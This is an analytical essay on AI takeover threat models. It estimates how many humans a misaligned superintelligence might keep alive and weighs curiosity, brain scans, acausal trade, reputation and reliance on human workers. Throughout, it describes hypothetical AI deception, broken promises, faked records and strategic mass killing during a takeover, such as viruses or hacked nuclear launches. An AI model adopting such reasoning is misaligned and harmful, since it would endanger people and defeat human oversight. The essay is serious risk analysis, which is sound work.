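The anthropologist Cameron Smith made the highest estimate in *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014). For a voyage of only 150 years, he recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people, and called 40,000 a safe figure, with an effective population size (Ne) of 23,400. At the same ratio of Ne to total population, Marin and Beluffi's crew of 450 would have an Ne of about 263 and would lose over a quarter of its heterozygosity on the way to Proxima Centauri b.

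Smith's number is so much larger mainly because he set a higher target. *World ships* (2020), which reviews these estimates, explains that he wanted about 10,000 people to arrive, since natural human breeding populations are about that size. He also expected at least one severe catastrophe, and a crew in space has nowhere to flee. His simulations suggested that around 2,000 people could last for some centuries, but he didn't recommend so few. *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* reports a talk in which he asked space planners whether they wanted to "just squeak by."

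Another anthropologist, John Moore, had suggested 150 to 180 people for a 200-year mission, a figure that *HERITAGE* (2017) quotes. He had studied hunter-gatherers, who have lived in small bands for many thousands of years. But those bands always intermarried with their neighbours, which people on a ship could not do.

*World ships* favours villages of about 1,000 people, close to the average for the early farming villages it lists. Its example ship has about 4,000 people in eight villages, which are far enough apart for one to go into quarantine while the others carry on.

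Smith's reasons apply less to a superintelligence, which could repair a habitat, stop an epidemic, or build a dozen separate habitats and move a few people between them each generation. It could probably make the species last with one or two thousand people. The usual guess of a few thousand leaves a margin for accidents.

### Freezers and languages

Frozen sperm, eggs and embryos would lower the number further. Cells from n unrelated people preserve, on average, all but 1/(2n) of a population's heterozygosity, so samples from 50 people would hold 99% of it. A living population loses some heterozygosity with each generation, but frozen cells don't. There would then need to be only enough living people to bear and raise the next generation, because the frozen cells would preserve the species' genetic variety.

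Gene editing would have a similar effect. With a library of genomes on a computer, an AI could put back a variant that had disappeared or correct a harmful one that had become common. If it also had artificial wombs, the number of living people it needed could fall to zero.

The number rises if the AI wants to preserve human cultures as well as human genes. People speak about 7,000 languages. If each needed a village of 1,000 people to stay in daily use, keeping them all would take seven million people, less than a thousandth of those now alive. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, since many languages already have fewer speakers and others might need more. A village that size could keep up its language and songs, but it would be far too small to run a football league or a film industry.

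### The case for a curious AI

Elon Musk gave a well-known version of the argument from curiosity in July 2023, when his company xAI was new. He said that a "maximally curious" AI trying to understand the universe would favour humanity, because humanity is more interesting than its absence, just as Earth is more interesting than Mars. This is a reason to keep humans, but it doesn't settle how many, because Earth with a million people would still be far more interesting than Mars.

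Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. He suggested that an AI might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles and then run simulations. It might also lose interest, he wrote, just as scientists have built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen and then gone back to other experiments. He predicted that the AI would scan everybody, kill them because they were inconvenient, use the scans for simulations, and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

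Some of this is a joke, and Alexander doesn't say how he arrived at a few thousand. In another of his examples, an AI comparing suffering with flourishing might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, which would need many more people. In a third, an AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, which would slowly end the species.

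Yudkowsky and Soares agree with him about the danger. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, they write that a superintelligence that cared most about truth would be lethal, because happy and free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths.

The number depends largely on why the AI is curious. *Maximal curiousity is not useful* points out that people mostly want the truth in order to make useful predictions, though a child who loves dinosaurs learns about them for a different reason. An AI with practical curiosity would need only enough people to predict humans as accurately as its plans required, which might be very few once humans could no longer affect those plans. An AI that felt about us as the child does about dinosaurs might want a great many.

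### How quickly a bigger sample stops helping

Suppose half of all humans have some trait, and the AI estimates the share from a random sample of n people. The typical error is

√(0.25/n)

The error in the estimate is 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 people and about 0.0006 points with eight billion, so keeping nearly eight billion more people would reduce it by just under half a point. To halve the error, the AI has to keep four times as many people.

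The square of the error shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so in the earlier model we can set the value of keeping N people at K(1 − 1/N), with K as before. If each further person takes a share c of the AI's resources, and there is no fixed overhead, the best number to keep is √(K/c). When keeping everyone would take a billionth of its resources, an AI with a K of a trillionth keeps about 2,800 people, and one a thousand times as curious keeps about 89,000. But if each person required only their upkeep, even the less curious AI would keep everyone, because it would still learn something from an eight-billionth subject.

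Genetic variants give a similar result. In the simplest model, which assumes random mating in a population of constant size, the number of variants that turn up among n people is proportional to

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(2n − 1)

The sum runs to 2n − 1 because each person has two copies of the genome, and it grows roughly with the logarithm of n. It is about 10.5 for 10,000 people and 24.1 for eight billion, so 800,000 times as many people yield about 2.3 times as many variants. An AI that valued every new variant equally would have a logarithmic preference over the number of people, and it would keep many more of them than an AI that only wanted accurate averages.

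### What a small sample misses

The simple genetic model is badly wrong about very rare variants, because the human population has grown enormously. Each of us is born with roughly 60 new mutations, so the people now alive carry about 480 billion of them. The genome has about three billion letters, and each can change into three others, so about nine billion single-letter changes are possible. Almost every one that is compatible with life probably exists in somebody. A sample of ten thousand people would have only about 600,000 new mutations.

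A small sample would also probably miss rare traits. If one person in a million has some unusual ability, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of including anyone who has it. The AI would need a sample of about three million for a 95% chance.

But the AI wouldn't have to choose at random. About 8,000 people in the world have that ability, and an AI with full access to everyone could find them and keep ten. If it did this for 10,000 different rare traits, it would keep at most 100,000 people. It would need a large population to search, but it wouldn't have to keep that population afterward.

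The study of whole societies gives an AI a better reason to keep a lot of people. An AI that wants to know how countries go to war, or why a currency collapses, has a sample of only about 200 countries. If half of all countries had some feature, an estimate of that share from 200 countries would have an error of about 3.5 percentage points, seven times the error from 10,000 individuals. For such questions all of humanity is a small sample, and the AI might want more people than there are. A thousand separate societies of a million people each would total a billion people.

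A sample also can't replace history in progress. If the AI kept only a few thousand people, it would never learn what the rest would have done next. But it would already have changed the course of history by taking over, and what people did under its control would be a poor guide to what they would have done without it.

### Recording people instead of keeping them

One answer to all of this, from Alexander's prediction, is that the AI could record people and then do without them. A person's genome takes up about 1.5 gigabytes without compression, so everybody's would fit in today's data centres. Brain scans would need far more storage, but they would also preserve each person's memories, skills and languages. An AI that wanted to know about every individual, including the rarest, could use these records instead of keeping anyone alive.

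A scan records only what somebody is like at one moment. To find out what people would do next, the AI would have to run the scans together in a simulated society. It could then run the same decade a thousand times and change one thing each time, which it couldn't do with a real society. It might keep some living humans to check that the simulations were accurate, and a few thousand would be plenty for that.

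An AI that wants to scan everyone may end up keeping everyone alive. It has to reach people to scan them, and the delay this causes may be most of what it gives up by keeping them. Once it has accepted that delay for the sake of the scans, even slight curiosity about what the originals would do might be enough for it to keep them all. This argument fails if the AI can scan people where they are much faster than it can move them somewhere safe, or if the scan destroys the brain.

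### Keeping humans in case they prove useful

An AI that sees no use for humans today might find one later. Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter on the forum LessWrong to a future AI that they assume neither loves nor hates us. They write that the AI will learn a great deal more than it knows now, so it should value keeping its options open. The AI might be able to bring humans back after killing them, but they ask whether it is sure that this would take fewer resources than preserving us. They also ask it to give us a few more centuries to look for ways to be worth keeping.

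The letter draws on Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI*, a similar appeal to an AI that is still improving itself and isn't yet all-powerful. Turchin argues that the atoms in our bodies are worth extremely little to such an AI, so even a small benefit from preserving humans would outweigh their value. Both appeals compare keeping humanity with destroying it, and neither considers keeping only some humans.

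One critic of the letter thought an AI might well keep a small, genetically viable population as a hedge against discovering a use for humans, but saw no reason for it to support billions. He wrote that we don't have to support a billion three-toed sloths to conserve them, since a few thousand would do. He also complained that the letter has no calculation showing that recreating humanity would take more resources than preserving it.

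The sloth comparison seems right about most of the uses an AI might discover for humans. A few thousand people could grow back to eight billion, so an AI that kept them could still have a large population later. But it would lose the particular people it didn't keep, and the institutions and ways of life that depend on large numbers. If it later needed any of these, the survivors couldn't supply them, although scans might.

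Option value is a better reason to keep everyone alive at first. An AI that hasn't yet worked out what humans are good for doesn't know which few thousand to keep, or whether its scans capture everything that matters. It can kill people later if it turns out not to need them, but it may not be able to bring them back. That gives it some reason to keep everyone alive while it is unsure, provided it loses little by waiting.

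That reason would weaken as the AI learned more. A commenter on the letter imagined being an AI that wants only to fill the universe with squiggles. The commenter wrote that it would probably keep humans in some form until it knew they were no help, but that it would eventually be capable of thinking of everything, so we shouldn't expect its uncertainty to save us for long. That could mean weeks for a mind much faster than ours. Miller and colleagues seem to have expected that their argument might fail, since they ask an AI determined to kill us to first make sure it has the technical ability to bring us back.

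## Keeping humans to trade with others or to reassure them

An AI that had no use for humans might keep some because somebody else wanted them. In the earlier model, the value of keeping N people would then be whatever the other party would trade for them. The number of survivors would depend more on that party's preferences than on the AI's.

### Aliens who might buy humans

As it spread through space, an AI might meet aliens, or AIs that aliens had built, and some of them might want humans. But Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one of them would already have taken Earth. Even if that civilisation and the AI moved towards each other at almost the speed of light, they wouldn't meet for about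 50 million years.

A living population would go through about two million generations in that time, whereas brain scans would only have to sit in storage. The AI could also sell the same scan to any number of customers. If they just wanted to know what humans were like, a few thousand scans would probably satisfy all of them. This supports premise 2, that a small number satisfies the AI's reason for keeping humans, and the number of living people could even be zero.

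Kinder aliens might want to rescue us, and they would presumably trade something for each person they could bring back. That would give the AI a reason to scan everyone, but not to keep anyone alive afterward. Even a customer who insisted on living humans from an unbroken line of descent wouldn't need all of us. The AI could take along a few thousand people and breed as many more as the customer wanted.

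The AI would also have to expect enough in return. If scanning everyone delayed its expansion by a month, it would lose about a quarter of a galaxy, and if it saw only a 5% chance of ever finding a buyer, the sale would have to bring in about five galaxies. Scanning a few thousand people might take much less time, so the AI might accept much less.

Replying to Greenblatt's notes, Soares doubted that a sale to aliens was nearly as likely as Greenblatt seemed to think, because it struck him as a specific and narrow outcome. He also expected most versions of it to involve something most people would call death. The aliens might buy several copies of you, wait billions of years before running one in a zoo, or alter your mind before restoring it. He was happy to acknowledge the possibility but didn't think a basic warning about AI needed to mention it.

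His point about death matters more here than his doubts about the probability, because even a very small chance of a sale might lead an AI to store scans, and it could do that without keeping anybody alive.

### Humans in other branches

In one common interpretation of quantum mechanics, the universe constantly splits into branches in which chance events turn out differently. In some branches, humans may have built a superintelligence that did what they intended. The people there can't communicate with our branch, but they might still be able to offer something in exchange for our lives through acausal trade, which relies on prediction.

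Matolcsi describes a concrete way to do this. He doesn't claim to have invented it, and traces the general idea to a message-board post by Rolf Nelson in 2007. It works like this:

1. Humans in a fortunate branch gain control of a large part of their universe. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build a superintelligence.
2. In some of the simulations, a misaligned AI takes over, and the humans watch what it does next.
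3. The AI passes if it leaves people unharmed, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and rewrites its own code so that people can live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether its world is a simulation.
4. If the AI passes, the humans reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it fails, the most it can expect is a server to run on.

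An AI that took over in our branch couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it spared Earth and its world was real, it would lose one planet, and if its world was simulated, it would gain ten. Let p be the chance that its world is a simulation run by people who will pay. Sparing us is then worthwhile if

10p > 1 − p

which is true whenever p is more than one in eleven. The AI might later work out that its world was real, but by then it would have bound itself to leave us alone.

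Matolcsi says that this isn't a trick, despite the title of his post, because people in fortunate branches would really be giving up planets so that people in unlucky ones could live.

### What those humans would pay for

The buyers would decide what to pay for, and Matolcsi has published the terms he would offer. He would pay ten planets for leaving humans alone, reduced in proportion to the number the AI killed during the takeover. He would still pay two planets if the AI permanently left some human population alive and free. He would also pay two if it killed everyone but ran uploads of them, provided the uploads had experiences like ours.

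Under this offer, an AI that kept five thousand people would get two planets, and one that kept everyone would get ten. Keeping the other eight billion people would thus bring it eight more planets, or an average of a billionth of a planet per person. If the planets are the size of Earth, that is about six trillion tonnes of matter per person, while the estimate mentioned earlier puts the matter needed for a comfortable life at eight tonnes. If upkeep were the only drawback, the AI would do better to keep everyone even if it put the chance of being in such a simulation at only one in a hundred billion.

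So premise 2 is false for an AI with this kind of customer. But the minimum payment of two planets gives an AI that has already killed most people a reason to spare the rest.

But ten planets would be worth less than what the AI would lose from even a second's delay. Matolcsi accepts that delay might be the AI's main loss from sparing people, and says the buyers should find out how much it expects to lose and offer considerably more. He estimates that a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million of the reachable resources, including any that rival aliens took in the meantime. He thinks enough people alive today care about their families and friends that the buyers could offer that much. If they made up for the whole delay, the AI would gain nothing by leaving people behind to save time.

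These terms are only one person's, and Matolcsi says that an AI shouldn't expect him personally to run the simulation. But his reason for accepting them is probably typical of the people who would. Somebody who only wanted to maximize total happiness wouldn't make this trade, because ten planets at home could hold far more happy people than one Earth elsewhere. Matolcsi would make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. People with that motive want particular individuals to live, so a reserve of five thousand strangers would be a poor substitute.

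Which individuals the buyers cared about might depend on how long ago their branch split from ours. If it split 35 years ago, its older inhabitants would have counterparts here, and Greenblatt suggested that they might care about those other versions of themselves and their children. Almost nobody under 35 here would exist there, so our younger people would be strangers to the buyers, who might still want to save them.

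### Whether they could afford everyone

Soares thinks buyers like these may be too poor. If the AI's victory was close to inevitable, the branches where humans won would be very rare, and each would have an enormous number of lost branches to pay for. Suppose that humans could have won only through 75 separate coincidences, each as likely as a coin landing heads. There would then be one surviving branch for every 2^75, or about 38 billion trillion. The survivors couldn't buy even one star in each lost branch if they gave up everything they had. (Soares later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point at which a star becomes unaffordable, and not as an estimate.)

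Branches that split from ours generations ago might include more survivors. But those survivors would also have many more lost populations to think about, and less reason to choose ours.

Greenblatt answered that history is more sensitive to chance than this, since tiny random events determined whether Soares was born. If Soares's existence lowers the risk of takeover by even one in ten billion, at least roughly that share of branches should survive. Soares agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough if they could happen at any time in the last fifty years, but he was much less sure that 75 would be enough if they had to start now.

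With one surviving branch for every ten billion, survivors who gave up 1% of all their resources could offer each AI only about a trillionth of what it could reach. That would compensate the AI for the 44-hour delay worked out earlier, which might not be long enough to shelter everyone. So the AI might keep only some of us alive, even though the survivors wanted to save us all.

One commenter on Matolcsi's post thought that simulations wouldn't get around this. The commenter argued that in an ordinary negotiation, a side with a small chance of winning a fight can expect only a similarly small share of the prize. Humanity's share might support a year of survival but not a billion years. If keeping people alive took only upkeep, a share that supported everyone for a year could support five thousand people for 1.6 million years. Buyers with so little to offer would have to choose between saving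 everyone now alive and saving just enough people to continue the species, and the second option would do little for Matolcsi's friends.

It is also possible that nobody would pay to keep humans alive. Soares pointed out that humans would compete with other bidders, such as a distant AI that offers to turn its last two planets into paperclips if this one will turn a planet into staples. Another commenter compared a promise to pay with a child's promise to spend all their money on comic books when they grow up, since people might see no reason to keep the promise once they were safe. Matolcsi replied that he was asking for only a hundred-millionth of the money, and thought an adult would usually keep a solemn promise that small.

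### Simulators with an unknown pass mark

Somebody other than friendly humans might be running the simulation. Soares sees no particular reason to expect simulators to reward an AI for being nice to us. They might reward it for achieving its own goals as efficiently as possible, or for something we would never think of. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a civilisation like ours are the most obvious candidates, since they have a reason to simulate this moment. But he agrees that an AI could become so uncertain about the simulators that it ignored them.

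An AI that did suspect a test of its treatment of humans wouldn't know how many it had to keep. Say it thinks the pass mark is somewhere between one person and eight billion, with each doubling in that range equally likely to contain it. Its chance of passing if it keeps N people is then

ln(N) / ln(8 billion)

Keeping five thousand people gives the AI about a 37% chance, and keeping four billion gives it about 97%. This is the logarithmic preference again, although in this case the AI is only hedging and doesn't care about humans at all.

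The even spread is probably a bad assumption, because testers would be more likely to choose some numbers than others. If they wanted to know whether the AI would kill weaker beings for a small gain, they would want everyone alive. If they were studying whether intelligent species survive the invention of AI, a few thousand people might be enough. An AI that thought these two tests equally likely would have a 50% chance of failing if it kept only a few thousand people, but would pass either test if it kept everyone. If keeping everyone takes hardly any more resources, an AI unsure what the testers want has a reason to do so, unless it thinks they are about as likely to reward ruthlessness as mercy.

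### Reputation among strangers

An AI might also spare humans to make a good impression on civilisations it hadn't yet met. If it destroyed the species that made it, those civilisations could reasonably conclude that it was dangerous to weaker agents and an unreliable partner. They might refuse to trade with it, or punish it if they were on good terms with their own creators. The AI would have this reason to spare us even if no such civilisations existed, as long as it thought them likely enough to justify the precaution.

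But strangers learn little about someone's character from a good deed that takes almost no sacrifice. A billionaire who gives a ten-thousandth of his fortune to charity might be generous or might just want publicity. A ruthless AI could keep a small human reserve as easily as a benevolent one could. To distinguish itself from a ruthless AI, a benevolent one would have to keep more people and treat them better.

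Even keeping all of us alive might be too small a sacrifice to convince strangers, because a ruthless AI could accept a month's delay too. Giving humanity a few galaxies would be more convincing. Strangers could still learn something from the number of survivors. An AI that kept five thousand people would have let 99.99994% of its creators die when it could easily have saved them, which would give strangers little reason to trust it.

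The strangers might judge it by a lower standard if they cared about us only as a species. Countries sometimes object to each other's treatment of animals, as Australia has objected to Japanese whaling. But the international rules on whaling began as a way to maintain whale stocks, and such rules allow a lot of killing.

A more serious problem is that strangers would find it hard to check how the AI had treated us. It could alter a few thousand people to always smile for visitors, or kill everyone and fabricate the records. If strangers expected this, they would ignore the evidence, and the AI would have no reason to keep anyone alive to reassure them. The only strong reply is that an AI that really was looking after its creators would want to prove it, and could invite inspectors. The AI might also find it hard to hide how many of us there used to be, because light from our cities has already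 left the solar system.

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested that AIs might not need to reassure each other by keeping humans alive, because they could inspect each other's minds or jointly build a third AI that both trusted. An AI might refuse to be inspected by a possibly stronger stranger, since that could expose its weaknesses. But if inspection was safe, it would show what the AI was like, and our survival would add little further reassurance.

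Reputation therefore supports premise 2 if strangers can't check how we're doing or care only about the species, but undermines it if they can see everything and judge the AI by how it treated each of us.

### Promises made before the takeover

An AI that was still too weak to take over alone might promise people safety in return for their help. It would only have to promise this to those whose help it needed, such as engineers, officials and soldiers. If it recruited 20,000 people and each insisted on safety for four relatives, it would owe protection to 100,000. In this invented example, the AI could keep its promises and still let almost everyone die.

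An AI that needed the public to stay calm might also promise that no one would be harmed. Whether that promise led it to keep eight billion people alive would depend on why it kept promises.

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence wouldn't keep its promises. They don't expect AIs to have anything like a human sense of honour, any more than human curiosity. They also say it would have no practical reason to honour its promises, since we couldn't punish it for breaking them and it would have no reason to give us a substantial fraction of the universe. It seems right that we couldn't punish it, but the point about the universe has much less force against a promise merely to keep people alive, which would take up a negligible fraction.

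Some people hope that an AI with a good enough decision theory would keep its word anyway, because reliable agents get better deals. Soares has argued that this works only if humans can tell whether the AI will keep its word and would refuse to help if it wouldn't. If they would help either way, the AI gains nothing by keeping its word. He also thinks that people who understood an AI's mind well enough to tell could probably build one that wanted to help them.

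Greenblatt points out in his Redwood Research notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies for a transitional period. This could protect a lot of people, but only until the AI no longer needed those allies. His estimates also leave out some of the cases where promises would matter most, because he doesn't count it as a takeover if the AI acquires its power by paying or trading with humans and largely keeps its side of the deals.

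An AI with no honour might still want strangers to think it had some, which would give it a reason to keep the promises they might find out about. If it had promised safety only to its 100,000 helpers and their families, it could let everybody else die and truthfully say that it had never broken a promise.

### How much weight trade deserves

Greenblatt attributed maybe 60% of his expectation that an AI would care slightly about humans to trade and the other 40% to the AI's own concern for us, though he said he didn't really know. He thought each was more likely than not to give an AI a reason to keep humans. He ran out of time to explain the trade mechanisms in his notes, but he argued there that trade would require only a tiny fraction of outside parties, each spending a non-trivial fraction of its resources.

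A reader of the Redwood Research notes gave much lower figures. The reader put about 1% on the AI itself caring about humans, 1% on acausal trade with humans in other branches, and 5% to 10% on aliens, counting both acausal trade with them and keeping humans to trade when the aliens arrived. The reader thought the branches where humans won would be too sparse to have much to bargain with.

These are only guesses, but trade accounts for about nine-tenths of the reader's total, a larger share than in Greenblatt's. The reader and Greenblatt disagree much more about whether an AI would have any reason to keep humans than about whether that reason would come from outside the AI.

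The number of survivors depends more on who the AI would be trading with, and Greenblatt's 60% doesn't separate the possible partners. Humans in other branches would probably want everyone alive, but the reader gives them only 1%, and gives aliens five to ten times as much. The reader thought a trade with aliens could save us only if they were sad that humans didn't exist, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere couldn't make up for. Aliens could feel that way about our species and still be content with a few thousand of us.

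If the AI had both kinds of customer, the one who wanted more people kept alive would decide the number, provided the payment covered the extra cost.

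## Whether billions would die before any choice of number was made

An AI can choose how many people to keep alive only once it has secure control, and only from those who are still living. By then, the takeover might already have killed billions, or a rival might have left the AI no time to shelter anyone. The number of survivors would then depend much more on how the AI won than on how many humans it wanted to keep.

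### Whether people live or die if the AI does nothing

If an AI took over without much bloodshed and didn't wreck the planet, people would go on growing food and having children, and all eight billion would live unless the AI killed them. Even a faint reluctance to kill would save them if the AI gained nothing from their deaths. One participant in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?* thought that an AI trained on human culture would probably have such a reluctance, in the form of respect for the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI wouldn't create humans if there were none, but it would leave alone the ones it found, and it would do the same for octopus people.

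Now suppose the AI's industry is about to boil the oceans. Everyone will die unless the AI shelters them, so it has to decide how many shelter places to build. If five thousand people are enough for it, it builds five thousand places. It can end up with so few people just by stopping construction early, whereas on a livable Earth it would have to kill almost everyone.

An AI that cared slightly about humans but never acted on it would leave everyone alive if Earth were still livable, but let everyone die if Earth were ruined.

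Greenblatt and Soares both expect industrial expansion to kill everyone if the AI has no reason to prevent it. Soares adds that the AI could burn the biosphere for fuel. He recalled, without checking, that burning a square metre of it yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Burning all of it would give the AI about ten days' worth of sunlight, which Christiano called a rounding error compared with the delay from keeping Earth livable.

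An AI might not want to expand rapidly, perhaps because it dislikes change. Greenblatt gives this possibility only a little weight in his Redwood Research notes. If several AIs hold power and some want to expand quickly, rapid expansion will happen unless the others negotiate or fight to stop it, and an AI with no interest in expansion could still kill people through its other activities. But a single AI in full control could keep Earth livable by growing slowly.

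If the AI ignored people, they would probably survive at first and die later. Just after a takeover, its industry would be too small to ruin the planet, but it would eventually grow large enough to do so. An AI that preferred a small human population might therefore do nothing about the eight billion at first, then shelter only a few thousand when the oceans began to warm.

### Killing people in order to win

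Soares worries that people might build a second superintelligence, which would give an AI a reason to kill them even if it had no use for their atoms. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks in a footnote.

Christiano agreed that killing most humans might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail, but he thought humans would pose negligible danger to a very powerful one. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious inconvenience from humanity to much less than one in a billion using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

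Whether this protects us depends on how bad the inconvenience could get. For a patient AI, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything would be as bad as a five-year delay, which is enough to outweigh many weak motives for keeping us alive. For such a motive to protect us, the remaining risk would have to be well below one in a billion, or the worst that humans could do would have to fall well short of defeating the AI. Both seem likely once its robots are everywhere and people have no access to advanced computers.

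During the takeover, though, a slight regard for humans would matter very little. Suppose that killing most people would raise an AI's chance of winning from 98% to 99%. That extra percentage point is worth a hundredth of everything the AI hopes to have, which is ten million times the billionth it might give up to keep us alive. So Greenblatt thinks that an extremely small motive wouldn't do much to reduce deaths from the takeover itself, although an AI that made human survival one of its top priorities might spare many more people.

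It isn't clear that killing people would help an AI to win. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes thought that an AI only a little smarter than humanity would have to worry about missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and that an engineered virus would make the rest of its plan much simpler. Greenblatt replied that human coups are surprisingly bloodless, often because that is the best strategy. One objection is that coup leaders want people to rule over and an AI wouldn't. Greenblatt answered that regimes living off mineral wealth need very few of their citizens, but another commenter pointed out that these regimes still have to sell the minerals, and mass murder brings sanctions.

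Greenblatt's better argument is about timing. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional takeover scenario from 2025, describes an AI that builds up its power gradually. Killing large numbers of people early would have provoked a stronger response, and by the end, killing them made almost no difference to the AI's chance of success. This is only one story, but an AI that could win by waiting would have little to gain from starting a war it might lose.

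He also asked whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances compared with killing 30%. The answer would greatly affect the death toll, but it doesn't depend on how many people the AI would like to have afterward. An AI that stopped at 30% would have 5.6 billion people left when it chose how many to keep, and one that stopped at 90% would have 800 million. Winning a war wouldn't require reducing the population to a few thousand, though that many might survive if the AI killed everyone it could reach and missed a few.

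Another commenter worried that an AI with enough robots and factories to rebuild might start a nuclear war by hacking military systems or faking launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that a large exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity, with under a billion direct deaths, and he saw no strong argument that nuclear winter would kill far more. The commenter then accepted that their information was years out of date. On Greenblatt's guess, over six billion people would survive the war, and the AI would still have to decide what to do about them.

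An AI could also make people harmless by destroying their technology. A commenter on Soares's post argued that this would be easier than killing everyone, because eight billion cavemen couldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admitted that most people would still die without global supply chains. The world supported about a billion people in 1800 with hardly any machinery, so hundreds of millions might survive if enough of them could farm by hand. The number of survivors would depend on soil and skills, and the AI wouldn't have to choose it.

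The AI might also kill people to win before it had considered all its reasons for keeping them alive. If it realized only later that someone might trade for living humans, it would have fewer left to offer.

### How long an AI would need human workers

A weak AI has one strong reason to keep a great many people alive. AI Impacts, a research group, argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because it would need electricity from power stations that people run and repair. The specialised chips it runs on last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever created. Much of the knowledge involved exists only in engineers' heads, learned through apprenticeship, and other organisations have struggled to copy it.

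An AI might work out how to do all this alone, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tried. If it practised first, people would be much more likely to notice, because a chip factory is far harder to hide than the AI's aims. It might also persuade or force the necessary workers to help, but they live in many countries and work for rival companies, so this would be harder than winning over a small group. These arguments assume that the AI cares about the distant future. One that didn't might be willing to destroy itself along with us, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

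A reader objected that the post contains no serious attempt to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so misses obvious ways to make it easier. The objection has some merit, because chips that last for years would give an AI that long to learn how to replace them, and it could keep the engineers while killing other people. But the engineers depend on farmers, miners, truck drivers and doctors, so an AI that needed a working chip industry would need much of the world economy until it had machines to do those people's work. Until then, five thousand people would be far too few.

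This protection is strongest when killing people would otherwise be most tempting, because an AI weak enough to fear humans is probably weak enough to need them. The dangerous period would begin when robots could do all the necessary work but humans could still fight back. The commenter who suggested a virus placed it at this point, once there were enough robots to do without us. An AI that became much stronger than humanity before its robots could replace human workers might never go through such a period, and could let people live until it had time to decide how many to keep.

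### Several AIs in a hurry

Christiano thought in 2023 that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares didn't expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI would probably gain a decisive advantage quickly.

An AI in a race can lose far more by keeping people alive than an AI without rivals. Suppose two AIs start with equal industries that double every month, and each will end up with a share of the universe in proportion to its industry. If one pauses for a month to move people into shelters, its rival becomes twice its size, and its share falls from a half to a third. That loss, one-sixth of the universe, is about ten billion times what a lone AI would lose from the same delay. Even a two-day pause would lose it more than 1% of the universe, which is too much for a slight regard for humans to justify.

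Both AIs could avoid this loss by agreeing to pause. But as one commenter on Soares's post pointed out, AIs negotiating how to divide the universe might leave us out of the agreement. Colonial powers, for example, often fought each other and still took over other people's countries.

MacAskill sees the presence of many AIs as a reason for hope. In his comments on Hutchinson's post, he wrote that some humans will survive if a tiny fraction of AIs care a tiny amount about keeping them. Suppose the AIs that care hold a millionth of all resources and would give up a billionth of their share, which is a quadrillionth of the total. Together they could compensate the others for a delay of less than three minutes. If sheltering everyone takes a month and the time is proportional to the number of people, that is long enough to shelter about 480,000. MacAskill could then be right that some humans would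 survive even if 99.99% of us died. If there is no delay and people need only food and power, even these AIs could easily support everyone.

A world with many rogue AIs is also more dangerous before anyone wins. Greenblatt points out that having more of them makes it more likely that at least one would benefit from something like a pandemic. Failed takeover attempts could also kill people, and an AI that feared a rival's coup might try a risky plan sooner.

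### How Greenblatt reaches his forecast

Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort and very speculative, but he shows more clearly than other forecasters how he reached his figures of 25% for extinction and about half for expected deaths:

1. He gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that impatience, a race or a failure to act defeats such a motive. This leaves about a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough.
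2. He gives perhaps a 30% chance of a large motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources. Since a large motive would probably overcome the obstacles, he lowers the 20% to about 15%. He then allows a little for AIs that don't want rapid expansion.
3. He concludes that industrial expansion has a 25% chance of killing a high fraction of people, including a 15% chance of killing everyone. On average it kills about 30% of people. Extinction accounts for 15 percentage points of this, other cases with a high death toll for seven, and cases with a lower toll for roughly another seven.
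4. He adds an 8% chance that AIs actively want to kill many people, or to do something to them that amounts to death. This includes a 4% chance of extinction.
5. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover itself to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone.

Combining the three chances of extinction as if they were independent gives about 22%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings the total to about half.

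Greenblatt's figure for a high death toll from industrial expansion is close to the chance that the AI has no motive to keep humans or has one that fails. That chance is about 28% after his second step, before he makes a small allowance for slow expansion. His calculation therefore assumes that a motive strong enough to save anyone usually saves most people. He says that the effect of a small motive depends on the AI's exact preferences, but he doesn't estimate how often keeping a few thousand people would satisfy it.

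That could greatly increase the death toll. Suppose one in four of the motives that work are of this kind, and that they apply where only people in shelters survive. Another 18% of takeovers would then end with nearly everyone dead. His estimate of the chance of extinction would stay the same, because a few thousand people would still be alive. The one-in-four figure is invented, but no published estimate is available.

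In later comments on his notes, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to maybe 35%, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at maybe 25%. He said much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction, so he may have counted some outcomes with a few survivors as extinction.

### Whether the death toll would be very low or very high

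One critic of Greenblatt's notes expects either relatively few deaths or almost total extermination. The critic's forecast has three parts:

- a 29% chance of extinction, or of a tiny fraction of humans living in zoo-like conditions
- an 8% chance that superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people
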